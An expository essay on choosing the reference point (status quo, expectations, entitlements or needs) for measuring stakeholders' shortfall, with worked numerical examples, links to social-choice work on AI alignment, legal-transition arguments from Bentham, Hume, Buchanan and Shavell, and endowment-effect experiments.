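# Choosing the reference point for measuring stakeholders' shortfall: status quo, expectations, entitlements or needs

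## What a shortfall is and why the reference point changes the decision

A shortfall is the amount by which a person's situation falls below a standard, called the reference point. In poverty statistics, for example, a household's poverty gap is the distance between its income and the poverty line, so the gap grows when a government raises the line, even if the household's income stays the same. Economists, moral philosophers and psychologists all use measures of this kind, but they disagree about where the standard should come from. The usual candidates are what people have now, what they expect, what they have a claim to and what they need.

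The question matters in practice for AI systems that serve many people. Developers usually fit a language model to people's wishes through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters compare pairs of outputs, a scoring program called a reward model learns to predict which they will prefer, and developers then train the language model towards outputs that score well. This only requires estimating what raters want if they agree, but Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when they disagree, the single score also determines whose wishes give way. Alignment is therefore a problem in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) also treats it this way and works out the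 welfare effects of several rules using real preferences about kidney allocation, charitable food distribution, chatbot answers and trolley problems.

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes a system that learns from each stakeholder how much weight to put on each feature of an outcome, scales every stakeholder's weights to the same overall length, and averages them into one objective for allocating donor hearts. A designer could instead tell a system to limit dissatisfaction by learning what each person values and choosing one option for everybody that leaves nobody too far short. This requires a reference point from which to measure each person's shortfall.

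### Terms

A stakeholder is a person whose welfare the decision affects and whose shortfall the system counts. The outcome level, u, is how well a stakeholder fares under an option. The reference point, r, is the level against which the system compares that outcome. The shortfall is then

shortfall = r − u if that is positive, and otherwise zero.

Someone who ends up at 45 with a reference point of 60 has a shortfall of 15. Someone who ends up at 75 with the same reference point has no shortfall, and the surplus of 15 doesn't count. To apply the minimax shortfall rule, the system finds the largest individual shortfall under each option and picks the option where it is smallest. This assumes that one point of u represents the same amount of welfare for every stakeholder, which economists have disputed for decades.

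There are four main candidates for r:

- The status quo is what a stakeholder has at a stated date before the decision.
- An expectation is what a stakeholder believes will happen (a predictive expectation) or believes ought to happen (a normative expectation).
- An entitlement is what a stakeholder has a valid claim to under a law, promise, contract or moral principle.
- A need is what a stakeholder must have to avoid serious harm, whether or not they want or expect it.

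A reference point can be used to explain how someone feels or to determine what others owe that person. Feelings depend on what the person expected: a worker who counted on a raise of 10 and got 5 is disappointed, while a colleague who counted on nothing and got 5 is pleased. Most of the experimental research concerns such feelings. O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2018) state that almost all of *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, their handbook chapter on models in which people judge outcomes against a benchmark, is about predicting what people do. Evidence that people resent losing what they have shows that others owe it to them only if we add a moral premise. A person can also have a good claim to something she gave up hoping for years ago, and may not feel its lack.

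### One example, four decisions

Suppose a system must choose among four options, P, Q, R and S, for three stakeholders. Ana is doing well now and expects to do slightly better. Ben has little and expects no more. Chi is in between and has high expectations. Each is entitled to 60, but their needs differ. Expectations here are predictions of what each person will get.

| | Ana | Ben | Chi |
|---|---|---|---|
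| Status quo | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| Expectation | 85 | 30 | 80 |
| Entitlement | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Need | 40 | 45 | 55 |
| Outcome under P | 80 | 30 | 60 |
| Outcome under Q | 75 | 30 | 70 |
| Outcome under R | 60 | 55 | 50 |
| Outcome under S | 70 | 45 | 55 |

No option is better than another for everyone, so the system has to trade one person's welfare against another's. The next table shows the largest shortfall for each option under each reference point, with the shortfalls of Ana, Ben and Chi in brackets.

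| Reference point | P | Q | R | S | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0 (0, 0, 0) | 5 (5, 0, 0) | 20 (20, 0, 0) | 10 (10, 0, 0) | P |
| Expectation | 20 (5, 0, 20) | 10 (10, 0, 10) | 30 (25, 0, 30) | 25 (15, 0, 25) | Q |
| Entitlement | 30 (0, 30, 0) | 30 (0, 30, 0) | 10 (0, 5, 10) | 15 (0, 15, 5) | R |
| Need | 15 (0, 15, 0) | 15 (0, 15, 0) | 5 (0, 0, 5) | 0 (0, 0, 0) | S |

The people, options and outcomes are the same in every row, but each row ends in a different choice. Most of the difference comes from Ben. Measured from the status quo, nobody has a shortfall under P, because it takes nothing from anyone, and it leaves Ben at 30. Measured from expectations, Ben still has no shortfall at 30, so the choice depends on Ana and Chi, and Q gives them equal shortfalls. When r is an entitlement of 60, leaving Ben at 30 gives him the largest shortfall in the group, so the rule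 chooses R, which takes away 20 of the points Ana has now. Measured from needs, the rule chooses S, the only option under which everyone has enough.

### When the reference point drops out

A designer could argue about r at length and then build a rule in which it has no effect. Take the plain gap, r − u, and let it go negative when someone has a surplus. Summed over the stakeholders,

sum of (r − u) = (sum of r) − (sum of u).

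If r is fixed, its sum is the same under every option, so the option with the smallest total gap is the one with the largest total outcome. In the example, the total outcomes are 170 for P, 175 for Q, 165 for R and 170 for S. The expectations add up to 195, which gives total gaps of 25, 20, 30 and 25. The needs add up to 140, which gives −30, −35, −25 and −30. Q has the smallest total gap in both cases, and would with any other fixed set of reference points. Likewise, under the averaging rule for heart transplants, subtracting a fixed personal benchmark from each stakeholder's utility doesn't change which allocation policy is best.

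Ignoring surpluses is enough to make the choice depend on r again. The sum of shortfalls equals the sum of plain gaps plus all surpluses above the reference points, and the size of those surpluses depends on r. In the example, minimizing summed shortfalls leads to P under the status quo, Q under expectations, R under entitlements and S under needs, the same choices as under the minimax rule. The four decisions therefore differ even without any special concern for the worst case, simply because Ana's surplus can't offset Ben's deficit. The effect disappears if r is so high that nobody reaches it under any option. With r at 100 for everyone, there are no surpluses to ignore, and the summed rule leads to Q, as summing plain gaps does.

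The reference point r also matters when minimising the largest gap, but only through how it differs between people. Raising every stakeholder's reference point by 10 raises every plain gap by 10, which leaves the choice unchanged. If all stakeholders share one reference point, the largest gap always belongs to whoever is worst off, so the rule becomes maximin, which picks the option whose worst-off person does best. In the entitlement row, where r was 60 for everybody, that option is R, whose worst-off person has 50, against 30, 30 and 45 under P, Q and S. If the common reference point is only 45, R and S both produce no shortfall, and the designer needs another reason to choose between them.

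Some designers will want proportional gaps, on the thought that missing 10 out of 20 is worse than missing 10 out of 100. Dividing by r gives

(r − u) / r = 1 − u / r,

so a sum of proportional gaps weights each person's outcome by 1/r. With the status quo as r, a point for Ben counts 80/30, or about 2.7, times as much as a point for Ana. If surpluses still count, this rule picks R under the status quo and under expectations, and Q under entitlements and needs. For needs the weights run against the purpose of the standard: Chi needs 55 to avoid serious harm and Ana needs 40, and for that very reason a point for Chi counts less. Proportions also require a scale with a real zero, which welfare scales often lack.

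All of these results assume that r is fixed. If the option chosen can change r, then the sum of r differs between options and no longer cancels when they are compared, even under the plain sum. A system can then shrink the gap by persuading people to expect less, without raising anyone's outcome.

### Gain-loss utility and loss aversion

Psychologists and economists who study how people react to gains and losses use a formula that sits between the total and the shortfall. O’Donoghue and Sprenger set out a version that Kőszegi and Rabin proposed in 2006. Adapted to the notation here, a person's gain-loss utility is

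u + η(u − r) when u is at or above r, and

u + ηλ(u − r) when u is below r.

η (eta) is the weight given to the comparison relative to the outcome. λ (lambda) is how many times as much a loss counts as a gain of the same size, so a λ above 1 means loss aversion. With η at 1 and λ at 2.5, a drop from 80 to 70 gives Ana 70 − 25 = 45, while a rise from 80 to 90 gives her 90 + 10 = 100.

In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson described offering his lunch companions a coin toss that paid $200 on one side and cost $100 on the other. One of them refused because he would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain. If he judged the bet only by its gains and losses, each in proportion to its size, he weighted losses more than twice as heavily as gains (λ > 2). The same asymmetry implies that owners will ask more for a thing than buyers will offer.

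People's choices can also shift when only the benchmark moves. O'Donoghue and Sprenger describe two problems from the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1979). In one, people receive 1,000 and then choose between a further 500 for certain and an even chance of a further 1,000. In the other, they receive 2,000 and then choose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both problems offer a choice between a sure total of 1,500 and an even chance of ending with 1,000 or 2,000. Most people took the sure amount in the problem about gains and the gamble in the problem about losses. Loss aversion alone does not produce this pattern. Kahneman and Tversky also assumed that each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. They took r to be the status quo in most problems, but allowed that people sometimes judge by "an expectation or aspiration level that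 differs from the status quo".

When λ is 1 the formula reduces to (1 + η)u − ηr, and a fixed r again has no influence on choice, a point that O’Donoghue and Sprenger make for a single person. For a group, the algebra gives a little more. Summing gain-loss utility over stakeholders yields

(1 + η)(sum of u) − η(sum of r) − η(λ − 1)(sum of shortfalls).

The middle term is constant when r is fixed, so the choice depends only on total outcome and total shortfall. One point of shortfall offsets η(λ − 1)/(1 + η) points of outcome. This weight is zero when there is no loss aversion. With η at 1 and λ at 2.5, it is 0.75, and the choice in the example is Q for the status quo and expectations, and S for entitlements and needs. With η still at 1, the weight exceeds 1 once λ exceeds 3, and the choices become P, Q, R and S respectively, as under the minimax rule.

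In this research, λ measures how strongly people react to falling below a benchmark they hold in mind. A designer who borrows it may be giving disappointment a fair weight, but the experiments don't show that the same weight is right for a broken promise or an unmet need.

### Whether one person's point equals another's

The sums and maxima above compare Ana's points with Ben's. Kenneth Arrow, whose impossibility theorem founded modern social choice theory, thought such comparisons were meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* contrasts this with Amartya Sen's view that a planner who ranks social options by desirability, rather than by counting votes, may be justified in using comparable measures of welfare and may even need them. Much of the later work assumed a common unit.

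Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, try to say when that assumption is justified. In their simplest case, there are two goods, and each person's utility is the quantity of the first good plus some personal function of the second. An extra unit of the first good therefore adds one point to anyone's utility, so it can serve as a common unit. They extend the idea to any well-behaved family of changes in the social state that adds the same number of points to everyone's utility. Once the planner picks such a unit, each person's utility is fixed except for an added constant.

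This suits shortfalls well, because a shortfall is a difference. Adding 10 to both Ben's outcome and his reference point leaves his shortfall unchanged. Measuring from the status quo, expectations or needs therefore requires a common unit but not a common zero. An equal entitlement to "60" requires both, because 60 must mean the same level of welfare for Ana as for Ben. A law that grants everyone the same thing, such as a room or a sum of money, avoids this extra requirement if the system works out what that thing is worth to each person.

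A common unit may not exist, though, and sometimes there are several. Caradonna and Raines show that different admissible units generally lead to different social rankings, and that choosing among them requires further economic or moral reasons. The choice of unit can also change which option a shortfall rule selects. Suppose Chi's scale should have been twice as fine, so that her outcomes and her entitlement all double. Her shortfall becomes 20 under option R and 10 under S, while Ben's shortfalls are still 5 and 15. The largest shortfall is now 20 under R and 15 under S, so the entitlement rule switches from R to S. The heart-transplant method involves such a choice because it scales every stakeholder's weights to the same length, regardless of how much each one cares about the outcome.

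Defenders of shortfall rules also have to answer a theorem in the same work. It implies that a planner who relies on a common unit of utility and otherwise keeps to Arrow's axioms must maximise the sum of utilities. Shortfall rules avoid this conclusion by giving up the axiom of independence, under which the ranking of two options may depend only on how people rate those two. Ranking R against S by the shortfall from the status quo brings in a third situation, the present one. That is a defect only if the present situation (or the promise, or the need) has no moral bearing on the choice, in which case it is hard to reject maximising the sum.

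### Shortfall rules in work on alignment

The standard objective in this field is the sum or, equivalently, the average. Halpern and colleagues show that it doesn't reflect how value is distributed, using two chatbot responses, one worth 2 to every user and the other worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but an egalitarian rule prefers the first, and so does a shortfall rule with the reference point r set at 2 for everyone.

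*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) takes the most egalitarian approach. It learns a separate reward function for each group of users and trains one model to maximise the lowest group's expected reward, with a penalty for drifting far from the original model. No group has a reference point of its own, so the rule is maximin, and in the example it would pick R. *Projection Optimization* (2025) comes closer to a true shortfall rule. Each group has a target set of acceptable reward levels, and one of the two proposed objectives minimises a weighted sum of squared distances from those sets. A group inside its target set adds nothing to the sum, and squaring makes one large miss count for more than several small ones. Deciding what belongs in a group's target set raises the same question as choosing a reference point.

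*Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) studies a single predictive model that serves several groups, with each group's prediction accuracy standing in for welfare. It shows that three well-known worst-group methods "differ only in their reference points". The first maximises the accuracy of the worst-served group and has no group-specific reference point. The second maximises the smallest gain over a baseline, which works like a status quo. The third, minimax regret, minimises the largest loss relative to the best result each group could have had alone. For Ana, Ben and Chi, minimax regret takes each person's best available level as r (80, 55 and 70). The largest shortfalls under the four options are then 25, 25, 20 and 15, so it picks S, which has the smallest.

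Han and colleagues object that all three methods treat a unit of improvement as equally meaningful for every group. Their own rule divides each group's gain over the baseline by the most it could have gained, and maximises the smallest of these fractions. They test it on predicting income from age among workers in North Dakota, using the 2018 American Community Survey. Age is about ten times more useful for predicting the incomes of non-white workers than those of white workers. Minimax regret gave non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement but left white workers worse off than the baseline, at −74% of theirs. The proportional rule gave both groups 57%. North Dakota is an extreme case, but across 400 combinations of state, grouping and predictive feature, the groups had nearly equal potential for improvement in only 27%.

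Minimax regret may be better than it looks in percentages. If the possible improvement is 1 unit for white workers and 10 for non-white workers, minimax regret leaves the groups about 1.7 and 1.8 units short of their best, while the proportional rule leaves them about 0.4 and 4.3 short. Anyone who thinks the groups' units are comparable will therefore prefer minimax regret, but anyone who thinks they aren't has reason to compare the percentages instead. Han and colleagues say that no single criterion is best in every setting.

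These rules all depend on how much people gain or lose, which ordinary preference data show poorly. According to Halpern and colleagues, one comparison from each rater cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one that is evenly split between strong opposite views. Two comparisons from each rater can be enough if preferences meet certain structural conditions, and the time a rater takes to answer may also indicate how strong the preference is.

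The reference point is harder to recover. In the usual statistical model of these comparisons, the chance that a rater prefers one response to another depends on the difference between the two utilities, and a fixed r cancels out of that difference just as it did out of the sum. Loss-averse raters might reveal something about r, because their utility changes slope at r. Otherwise, even a perfect record of what people prefer doesn't show what they have, expect, can claim or need, so a designer needs another source for r. The easiest is usually a record of what each person already has.

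## The status quo as the reference point

To set a reference point from a record of what people have, a designer must first decide which goods count, which date to use, and whether to include changes already under way. A stakeholder's r is then the value of those goods to that person on that date, measured on the same scale as u.

The choice of goods matters because a gain in one can hide a loss in another. Suppose Ana's 80 points are 50 from income and 30 from free time, and an option would give her 60 from income and 20 from free time. She has no shortfall if the system compares totals, but she is 10 points short on free time if it compares each good separately.

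The status quo is harder to define when something is already changing, because what someone currently has then differs from what they will get if they do nothing. Dean (2022) notes in *Where Do Reference Points Come From?*, a set of economics lectures, that early research used both meanings. If Ana will drop from 80 to 70 when her contract lapses, an option that leaves her at 75 puts her 5 below what she has now and 5 above what she would get by doing nothing. Dean cites two experiments from the 1990s that tried to separate attachment to the current state from a preference for inaction. One found only the preference for inaction, and the other found both.

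Using the level on the date itself requires no forecast. This helps if the system does its own forecasting, because it could otherwise lower r by predicting a decline. But the system is then blamed for losses it didn't cause, such as those from an illness that was already getting worse.

### Plans built on what people have

One argument for measuring from the status quo is about reliance:

1. People make lasting commitments based on what they have, such as buying a house near their job.
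2. Losing the thing wastes those commitments, while never having had it wastes nothing.
3. Taking something away therefore does more harm than failing to provide it.
4. A system meant to limit harm should therefore measure from what people have.

In *Principles of the Civil Code*, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham called never having a thing "a negative evil, and nothing more". He argued that a loss also upsets the owner's "plan of life" and alarms other owners, who then work and invest less. This argument is separate from the experiments on how highly people value things they own.

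Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, makes the argument more precise. He imagines a factory that installed a smoke scrubber to meet the pollution rules of the time, before a cheaper and better one came on the market. Suppose the old scrubber prevents 80 units of harm, and the new one prevents 100 and costs 30. A new factory should buy the new scrubber, since spending 30 prevents 100 units of harm. The existing factory would prevent only 20 more units by spending 30, so it may be better to exempt it, a policy known as grandfathering.

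This only works for durable investments. A firm can change at any time how often it inspects its tanks for leaks, so Shavell sees no reason for past practice to affect the rule. Likewise, reliance gives Ana a reason to keep a home she has arranged her life around, but little reason to keep a windfall she received last week.

Shavell also reaches his result without a reference point, by minimising the cost of precautions plus the expected harm. This suggests that the disruption from abandoned plans should be counted in the outcome, u. If a cut takes Ana from 80 to 60 and forces her to move house, which lowers her outcome by another 5 points, she ends up at 55. A system that records 55 already includes the disruption, so giving her loss extra weight because of it would count it twice. The reliance argument is therefore strongest where the outcome data leave out such disruption, as data on income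 alone would.

Louis Kaplow objects in *Transition Policy* (2003) that arguments from reliance are circular. People know that laws change often, and how far they rely on a law depends partly on whether they expect protection when it changes. Their reliance therefore can't by itself show that they should get protection. He also argues for analysing gains and losses from a policy change in the same way, whereas a shortfall rule ignores gains. His earlier article, *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986), compares uncertainty about government policy to other kinds of uncertainty, which people normally deal with through the market. According to Adler's summary of the point in *Legal Transitions*, compensating the losers weakens their incentive to anticipate desirable changes.

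*Legal Transitions and the Problem of Reliance* argues that this literature wrongly treats changes in the law like changes in the facts. Shavell thinks the case against exemptions holds only under strict liability, where people pay for whatever harm they cause, not where they must meet a set standard. Kaplow's argument seems more convincing for investors than for tenants or patients, who usually can't buy insurance against a new allocation rule.

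### Changes that everyone could accept

Another argument appeals to consent:

1. People have no reason to refuse a change that leaves them at least as well off as they are now.
2. An option with no shortfall from the status quo leaves everyone at least that well off.
3. Everyone could therefore agree to it.
4. A change that everyone agrees to is legitimate.

The economist James Buchanan developed the best-known version in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975). In the chapter *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, he says that any reform has to "start from here", because the present arrangement is the only one that exists. He denies that this is a defence of it, and says almost anyone would prefer some alternative. But he argues that someone who wants to impose a change without agreement has to explain who gave them the right to do so.

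Buchanan's own example shows that his argument doesn't quite lead to a shortfall rule. Two people, A and B, would end up with 10 and 2 units if they fought over everything. They agree to disarm, which leaves them with 15 and 7. Years later, A comes to believe that a new fight would leave them with 6 each. A may accept 13 and 9 to make the peace more secure. That division would leave A 2 units short of the status quo, so a shortfall rule would keep the division at 15 and 7 even though both parties prefer to change it. A's consent depends on what would happen if the agreement broke down, and only indirectly on what A has now.

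Ben could also refuse option P, even though it leaves him no worse off at 30, because agreeing to it means giving up the chance of 55 under R. Buchanan therefore wanted actual agreement. Munger and Vanberg (2021), in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, explain that he also wanted reformers to pay any compensation in full, because outside experts can't know what would satisfy someone. On this view, a computed shortfall of zero is only a prediction that the person would agree.

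Compensation makes more options acceptable, but the worst-off may have to provide it. If the stakeholders could transfer points, Ben could accept R and give Ana 20 of his 25-point gain. Ana would then have 80, Ben 35 and Chi 50, and nobody would be below the status quo. Liberty Matters (2013), an online discussion of Buchanan's work, raises the case of a status quo that already favours one group. Even there, a reformer who follows Buchanan has to compensate the favoured group for giving up its advantage. Buchanan also did not assume that people start with equal power. An Econlib essay on the book observes that those who are better at predation than production may have to be bought off before they consent.

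Vanberg (2004), in *The Status Quo in Contractarian-Constitutionalist Perspective*, writes that one of the most common objections to this approach is that it favours the status quo. Munger and Vanberg distinguish two versions of the objection. The first is that the present arrangement needs less support than its rivals. If five voters need a two-thirds majority to change it, a change takes four votes, so the present arrangement survives with only two supporters. The second is that people who like the present arrangement can block everyone else. Munger and Vanberg take both versions seriously but reply that critics need their own standard of legitimacy. Buchanan doubted that anyone could supply one independent of agreement. Entitlements and needs are two attempts to supply such a standard.

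The minimax shortfall rule is less rigid than requiring unanimity, because it still chooses an option when every option makes somebody worse off. But in those cases it can't rely on consent to justify the choice. If Ana must lose either 5 or 10, the rule picks 5, even though she may not have agreed to either loss.

### Records of what people have

The third argument is that a system needs a reference point it can check. Pay slips, leases and appointment books show much of what people have, but the system has to ask people about their hopes, and those who know how it uses their answers may exaggerate.

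In the example, Ben expects 30, and the rule chooses Q when it measures from expectations. If Ben claims to expect 60, the largest shortfall becomes 30 under P, Q and R but only 25 under S, so the rule switches to S. Ben gets 45 instead of 30 because of a claim that nobody can easily disprove, whereas a payroll record is much harder to fake.

People can still inflate their holdings. A department that knows its next budget will start from this year's spending has a reason to spend more now. The designer can prevent this by using a reference date from before anyone knew about the rule.

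A more serious difficulty is that it isn't always clear what someone has. In "Of the rules, which determine property", a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume considers a wild boar caught in a snare. The boar is in our possession if it can't escape, but nobody can draw an exact line between "can't" and "probably won't". Rights raise a similar problem for Buchanan, who describes a person's rights as expectations about how others will behave, provided that those others share them. Owning land means expecting other people to stay off it, and an owner with a doubtful title doesn't know what to expect. The status quo therefore consists partly of expectations, although its supposed advantage was that it avoided them.

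Records also leave things out. They may show Ben's wages and rent but not the neighbour who looks after his children for free. If an option moves him away from that neighbour, a system that relies on the records will find no shortfall. People who depend most on informal help are therefore more exposed to losses that the system doesn't count. Even complete records would show only the goods Ben has, so the system would still need a way to estimate what they are worth to him.

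### Unjust starting points

Ben has no shortfall from the status quo under any of the four options, so the rule gives no reason to choose one for his sake. This is true whether he has 30 because of bad luck, his own choices or theft.

Suppose Ana took 20 of her 80 points from Ben. Giving them back would help him, but if shortfall is measured from the status quo, only her shortfall of 20 would be recorded. Hume saw this problem in 1740. He thought people founding a society would naturally agree to keep what they already had. But he said nothing would be more pernicious than applying this rule forever, since "every injustice wou'd be authoriz'd and rewarded". He therefore wanted other grounds for property once a society exists, such as first occupation, long possession and inheritance.

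Bentham was more willing to accept the consequences. He told legislators to preserve the existing distribution of property everywhere, including in Russia, where by his own account the person who worked the land was a slave. He feared that any redistribution would threaten everyone's security, and that people would soon upset the new distribution, so that another would be needed. This may be a reason against repeatedly equalizing property, but it is a poor reason to refuse restitution to someone whose property was stolen.

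Buchanan says we must evaluate the status quo as if it were a legitimate contract, whatever its history, but the evaluation can still be unfavorable. If most people could expect a much better deal from renegotiation, the present one becomes harder to enforce, and those who benefit from it would be wise to give something up. He admits that they may refuse, especially if they control the government. Such concessions also help only people who can make trouble. If Ben is too ill or isolated to threaten anyone, Ana has no reason to offer him more.

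A defender of the status quo can reply that the system should correct the starting point first. Returning the 20 points gives reference points of 60 for Ana, 50 for Ben and 50 for Chi. The largest shortfall is then 20 under P and Q, 5 under S and zero under R, so the choice moves from P to R. This solves the problem in the example, but only because we know who took what. Hume pointed out that even well-proven titles become obscure after fifty years. The correction also requires a view about who is entitled to what. And it wouldn't help Ben if he had 30 because of an illness, since nobody would have wronged him.

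Another reply is to use some other standard to decide where people should end up, and use the status quo only to limit how fast they get there. Suppose the system aims for R but may not lower anyone by more than 5 points a year. Ana then goes from 80 to 60 over four years, while Ben rises from 30 to 55 in equal steps. Compared with an immediate change, Ana keeps an extra 15, 10 and 5 points in the first three years, a total of 30. Ben misses out on 18.75, 12.5 and 6.25, a total of 37.5. The delay is justified only if Ana's extra time to adjust is worth Ben's loss.

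This reply fits the reliance argument well, because people need time to change their plans and durable investments eventually wear out. The limit on the speed of change should therefore last no longer than the adjustment takes. Shavell criticises American rules that exempted old power plants for so long that owners could keep and substantially modify highly polluting ones. Such a limit also requires comparing each year with the year before, so the reference point has to move.

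### Fixed and rolling dates

A fixed reference point stays at the level someone had on one date. A rolling reference point is reset at regular intervals, so last year's outcome becomes this year's status quo. The difference in measured shortfall is small at first but grows if losses continue.

Suppose Ana starts at 80 and loses 2% of what she has left each year. After n years she has 80 × 0.98ⁿ.

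| Year | Ana's level | Shortfall from the year before | Shortfall from the original level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.4 | 1.6 (2%) | 1.6 (2%) |
| 5 | 72.3 | 1.5 (2%) | 7.7 (10%) |
| 10 | 65.4 | 1.3 (2%) | 14.6 (18%) |
| 20 | 53.4 | 1.1 (2%) | 26.6 (33%) |

With annual resets, the recorded shortfall never exceeds 2%, and in points it shrinks as Ana gets poorer. Compared with her original level, she has lost about 18% after ten years and a third after twenty. With the same losses, resetting every five years would raise the largest recorded shortfall to about 10%, and resetting every month would lower it to less than 0.2%.

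The date of the reference point can also change what the system does. Suppose it has to save money, either by cutting Ana's service by 2% every year or by making one permanent change that lowers Chi's by 3 points. With a rolling reference point, Ana's shortfall is at most 1.6 points each year, so the minimax rule selects her cut every year. With a fixed one, a second cut would put her 3.2 points below where she started, which is more than Chi's 3, so the rule switches to the change for Chi in the second year.

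Adding up the yearly shortfalls would reveal Ana's decline, but it would exaggerate the losses of someone whose situation goes up and down. A person who keeps alternating between gaining 5 points one year and losing 5 the next would build up a large total without ending any lower.

Measuring from a fixed date leaves later gains unprotected. If Ben had 30 on that date and has since risen to 60, the system could push him back to 30 without recording a shortfall, even if he has built his life around 60. Someone who arrived after that date also has no recorded level. Using the higher of the level on the fixed date and last year's level would protect Ana from a slow decline and Ben from a sudden fall, but it would still not record a gradual loss of Ben's later gains.

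Using a forecast as the reference point can hide even more of a loss than using a rolling date. If the reference point is what Ana would have under a predicted 2% decline, she has no shortfall in any year. Buchanan writes in a later chapter of *The Limits of Liberty* that "history produces an evolving status quo", and a system's yearly actions are part of that history.

Such a system can move a rolling reference point by changing people's circumstances, without persuading Ana of anything or intending to deceive anyone. Even if she remembers what she used to have, expects it back and complains every year, each cut lowers the level from which the system measures the next one. If the system's objective is to keep the largest yearly shortfall small, spreading a loss of 14.6 points over ten years looks about nine times better than imposing it at once, because the largest shortfall is 1.6 points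 instead of 14.6. Ana ends up at the same level either way, although she does benefit from the higher levels she keeps in the meantime.

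## The endowment effect and what it does to reported losses

A clinic's records may show that Ana has a weekly physiotherapy appointment, but not what it is worth to her. A system could ask her, but her answer would depend on how it framed the question. Her willingness to accept (WTA) is the smallest payment for which she would give up the appointment, and her willingness to pay (WTP) is the most she would pay to get it if she didn't have it. Standard economic theory predicts that the two will be nearly equal for anything cheap, because owning a cheap thing hardly makes a person richer. In practice, people usually ask for more than they would pay. Economists call this gap the endowment effect, and they disagree about its cause.

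### The gap that loss aversion predicts

The usual explanation in economics is loss aversion. Suppose that gaining a good is worth G dollars to people with a loss aversion of λ. An owner who sells gains the price but loses the good, which costs her λG. She breaks even at

WTA = λG.

A buyer gains the good but loses the price, which counts λ times. He breaks even when λ × WTP = G, so

WTP = G / λ.

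If G is 5 and λ is 1.5, the owner asks for $7.50 and the buyer offers $3.33, although the good would benefit both equally. The ratio between the two prices is λ², or 2.25. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, give a more general version, in which each additional dollar may be worth less than the one before.

If buyers don't feel ordinary spending as a loss, they offer the full $5, and the ratio of asking price to offer falls to λ. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*, think this is the normal case unless the price seems unusually high. A meta-analysis described in Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) puts the average λ at 1.955. With that value, owners should ask for 3.8 times what buyers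 offer if both feel a loss, and about twice what buyers offer if only the owners do.

### Mugs, pens and chocolate bars

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) ran the best-known test, reported in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*. They gave a mug that sold for $6 at the campus bookstore to every other student in a class of 44 at Cornell University. Owners marked the prices at which they would sell, and the other students marked the prices at which they would buy. The experimenters ran four such markets, announced the results of each, and then picked one at random and carried out its trades.

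The mugs were assigned at random, so about half of the 22, or 11, should have been sold to people who wanted them more. The four markets produced only 4, 1, 2 and 2 trades. The median owner wanted $5.25 to sell, while the median buyer offered between $2.25 and $2.75.

The same students had already traded tokens that the experimenters would redeem for a stated sum. Buyers and sellers of tokens named the same median price and traded about as often as predicted, so confusion and the effort of trading don't explain why so few mugs changed hands. Across the first four experiments, the students made 91% of the predicted trades in tokens and 31% of those in mugs, pens and other goods. In another experiment, the experimenters drew the price at random to remove any reason to haggle, but owners still wanted $5.75 and buyers offered $2.25.

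Kahneman and his colleagues then added a group of "choosers", who had no mug and chose, at each price, between a mug and the money. Choosers and owners faced the same options, since both would leave with either a mug or cash.

| Median value of a mug | Owners | Choosers | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 students at Simon Fraser University | $7.12 | $3.12 | $2.87 |
| 117 students at the University of British Columbia, with price tags on the mugs | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 |

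If loss aversion is the cause, the choosers' answer is G, because they gain something either way. On that assumption, losing a mug counted about 2.3 times as much as gaining one at Simon Fraser, while losing money counted only 1.1 times as much as gaining it. Nearly the whole gap therefore came from the owners, and Kahneman and colleagues concluded that people are reluctant to sell rather than reluctant to buy. The second group fits this conclusion less well, because the same calculation gives 2.0 for mugs and 1.75 for money.

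The effect also appears when no money is involved. In an experiment by Knetsch, 89% of students who had received a mug kept it when they could swap it for a chocolate bar, while 10% of those who had received the chocolate swapped it for a mug. In a class that was given a choice between the two, 56% took the mug.

Kahneman and colleagues also concluded that experience was unlikely to remove the gap between owners' and buyers' prices. Most of their experiments support this, but in one with 74 students, the ratio of the owners' median price to the buyers' fell from 3.8 to 1.8 over five rounds.

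### Replications and exceptions

Later studies have mostly found the gap, but its size varies a lot. In *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity* (2014), Tunçel and Hammitt found that the gap was smaller for ordinary private goods than for public goods and other goods not sold in shops. It was also smaller when people had experience of valuing the good, when the method gave them a reason to answer truthfully, and in more recent studies. They concluded that weak methods explain only part of the gap.

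The type of good matters because a system that serves the public will often decide about safety, clean air or medical care rather than mugs. For example, Richard Thaler reported in 1980 that people wanted ten to a hundred times as much money to accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of sudden death as they would pay to remove the same risk if they already faced it.

Kurt, Livingston and Young (2025), in *Using Bayes Factor Functions to synthesize evidence from replications of experiments*, registered a plan to repeat the mug experiment in five more classes at Bentley University, after six earlier runs. Each class has only about 20 to 35 students because the aim is to test a way of combining small studies. Data from five of the earlier runs pointed to a moderately large gap of about 0.61 standard deviations. The registration gives September 2025 as the end date but lists no final results.

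Experiments that ask people to imagine owning something have had mixed results. Ziano, Yao and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of ownership on liking and value*, repeated two of them with 1,312 online participants in total. In one, people who imagined owning a bottle of wine named higher prices than other participants did, by 0.65 and 0.49 standard deviations in two rounds of data collection. In the other, about a camera, the gap was 0.99 standard deviations in the original study but at most 0.10 in the repetitions. Many stakeholder surveys also ask about imagined gains and losses, so they may show a large gap or none, depending on the scenario.

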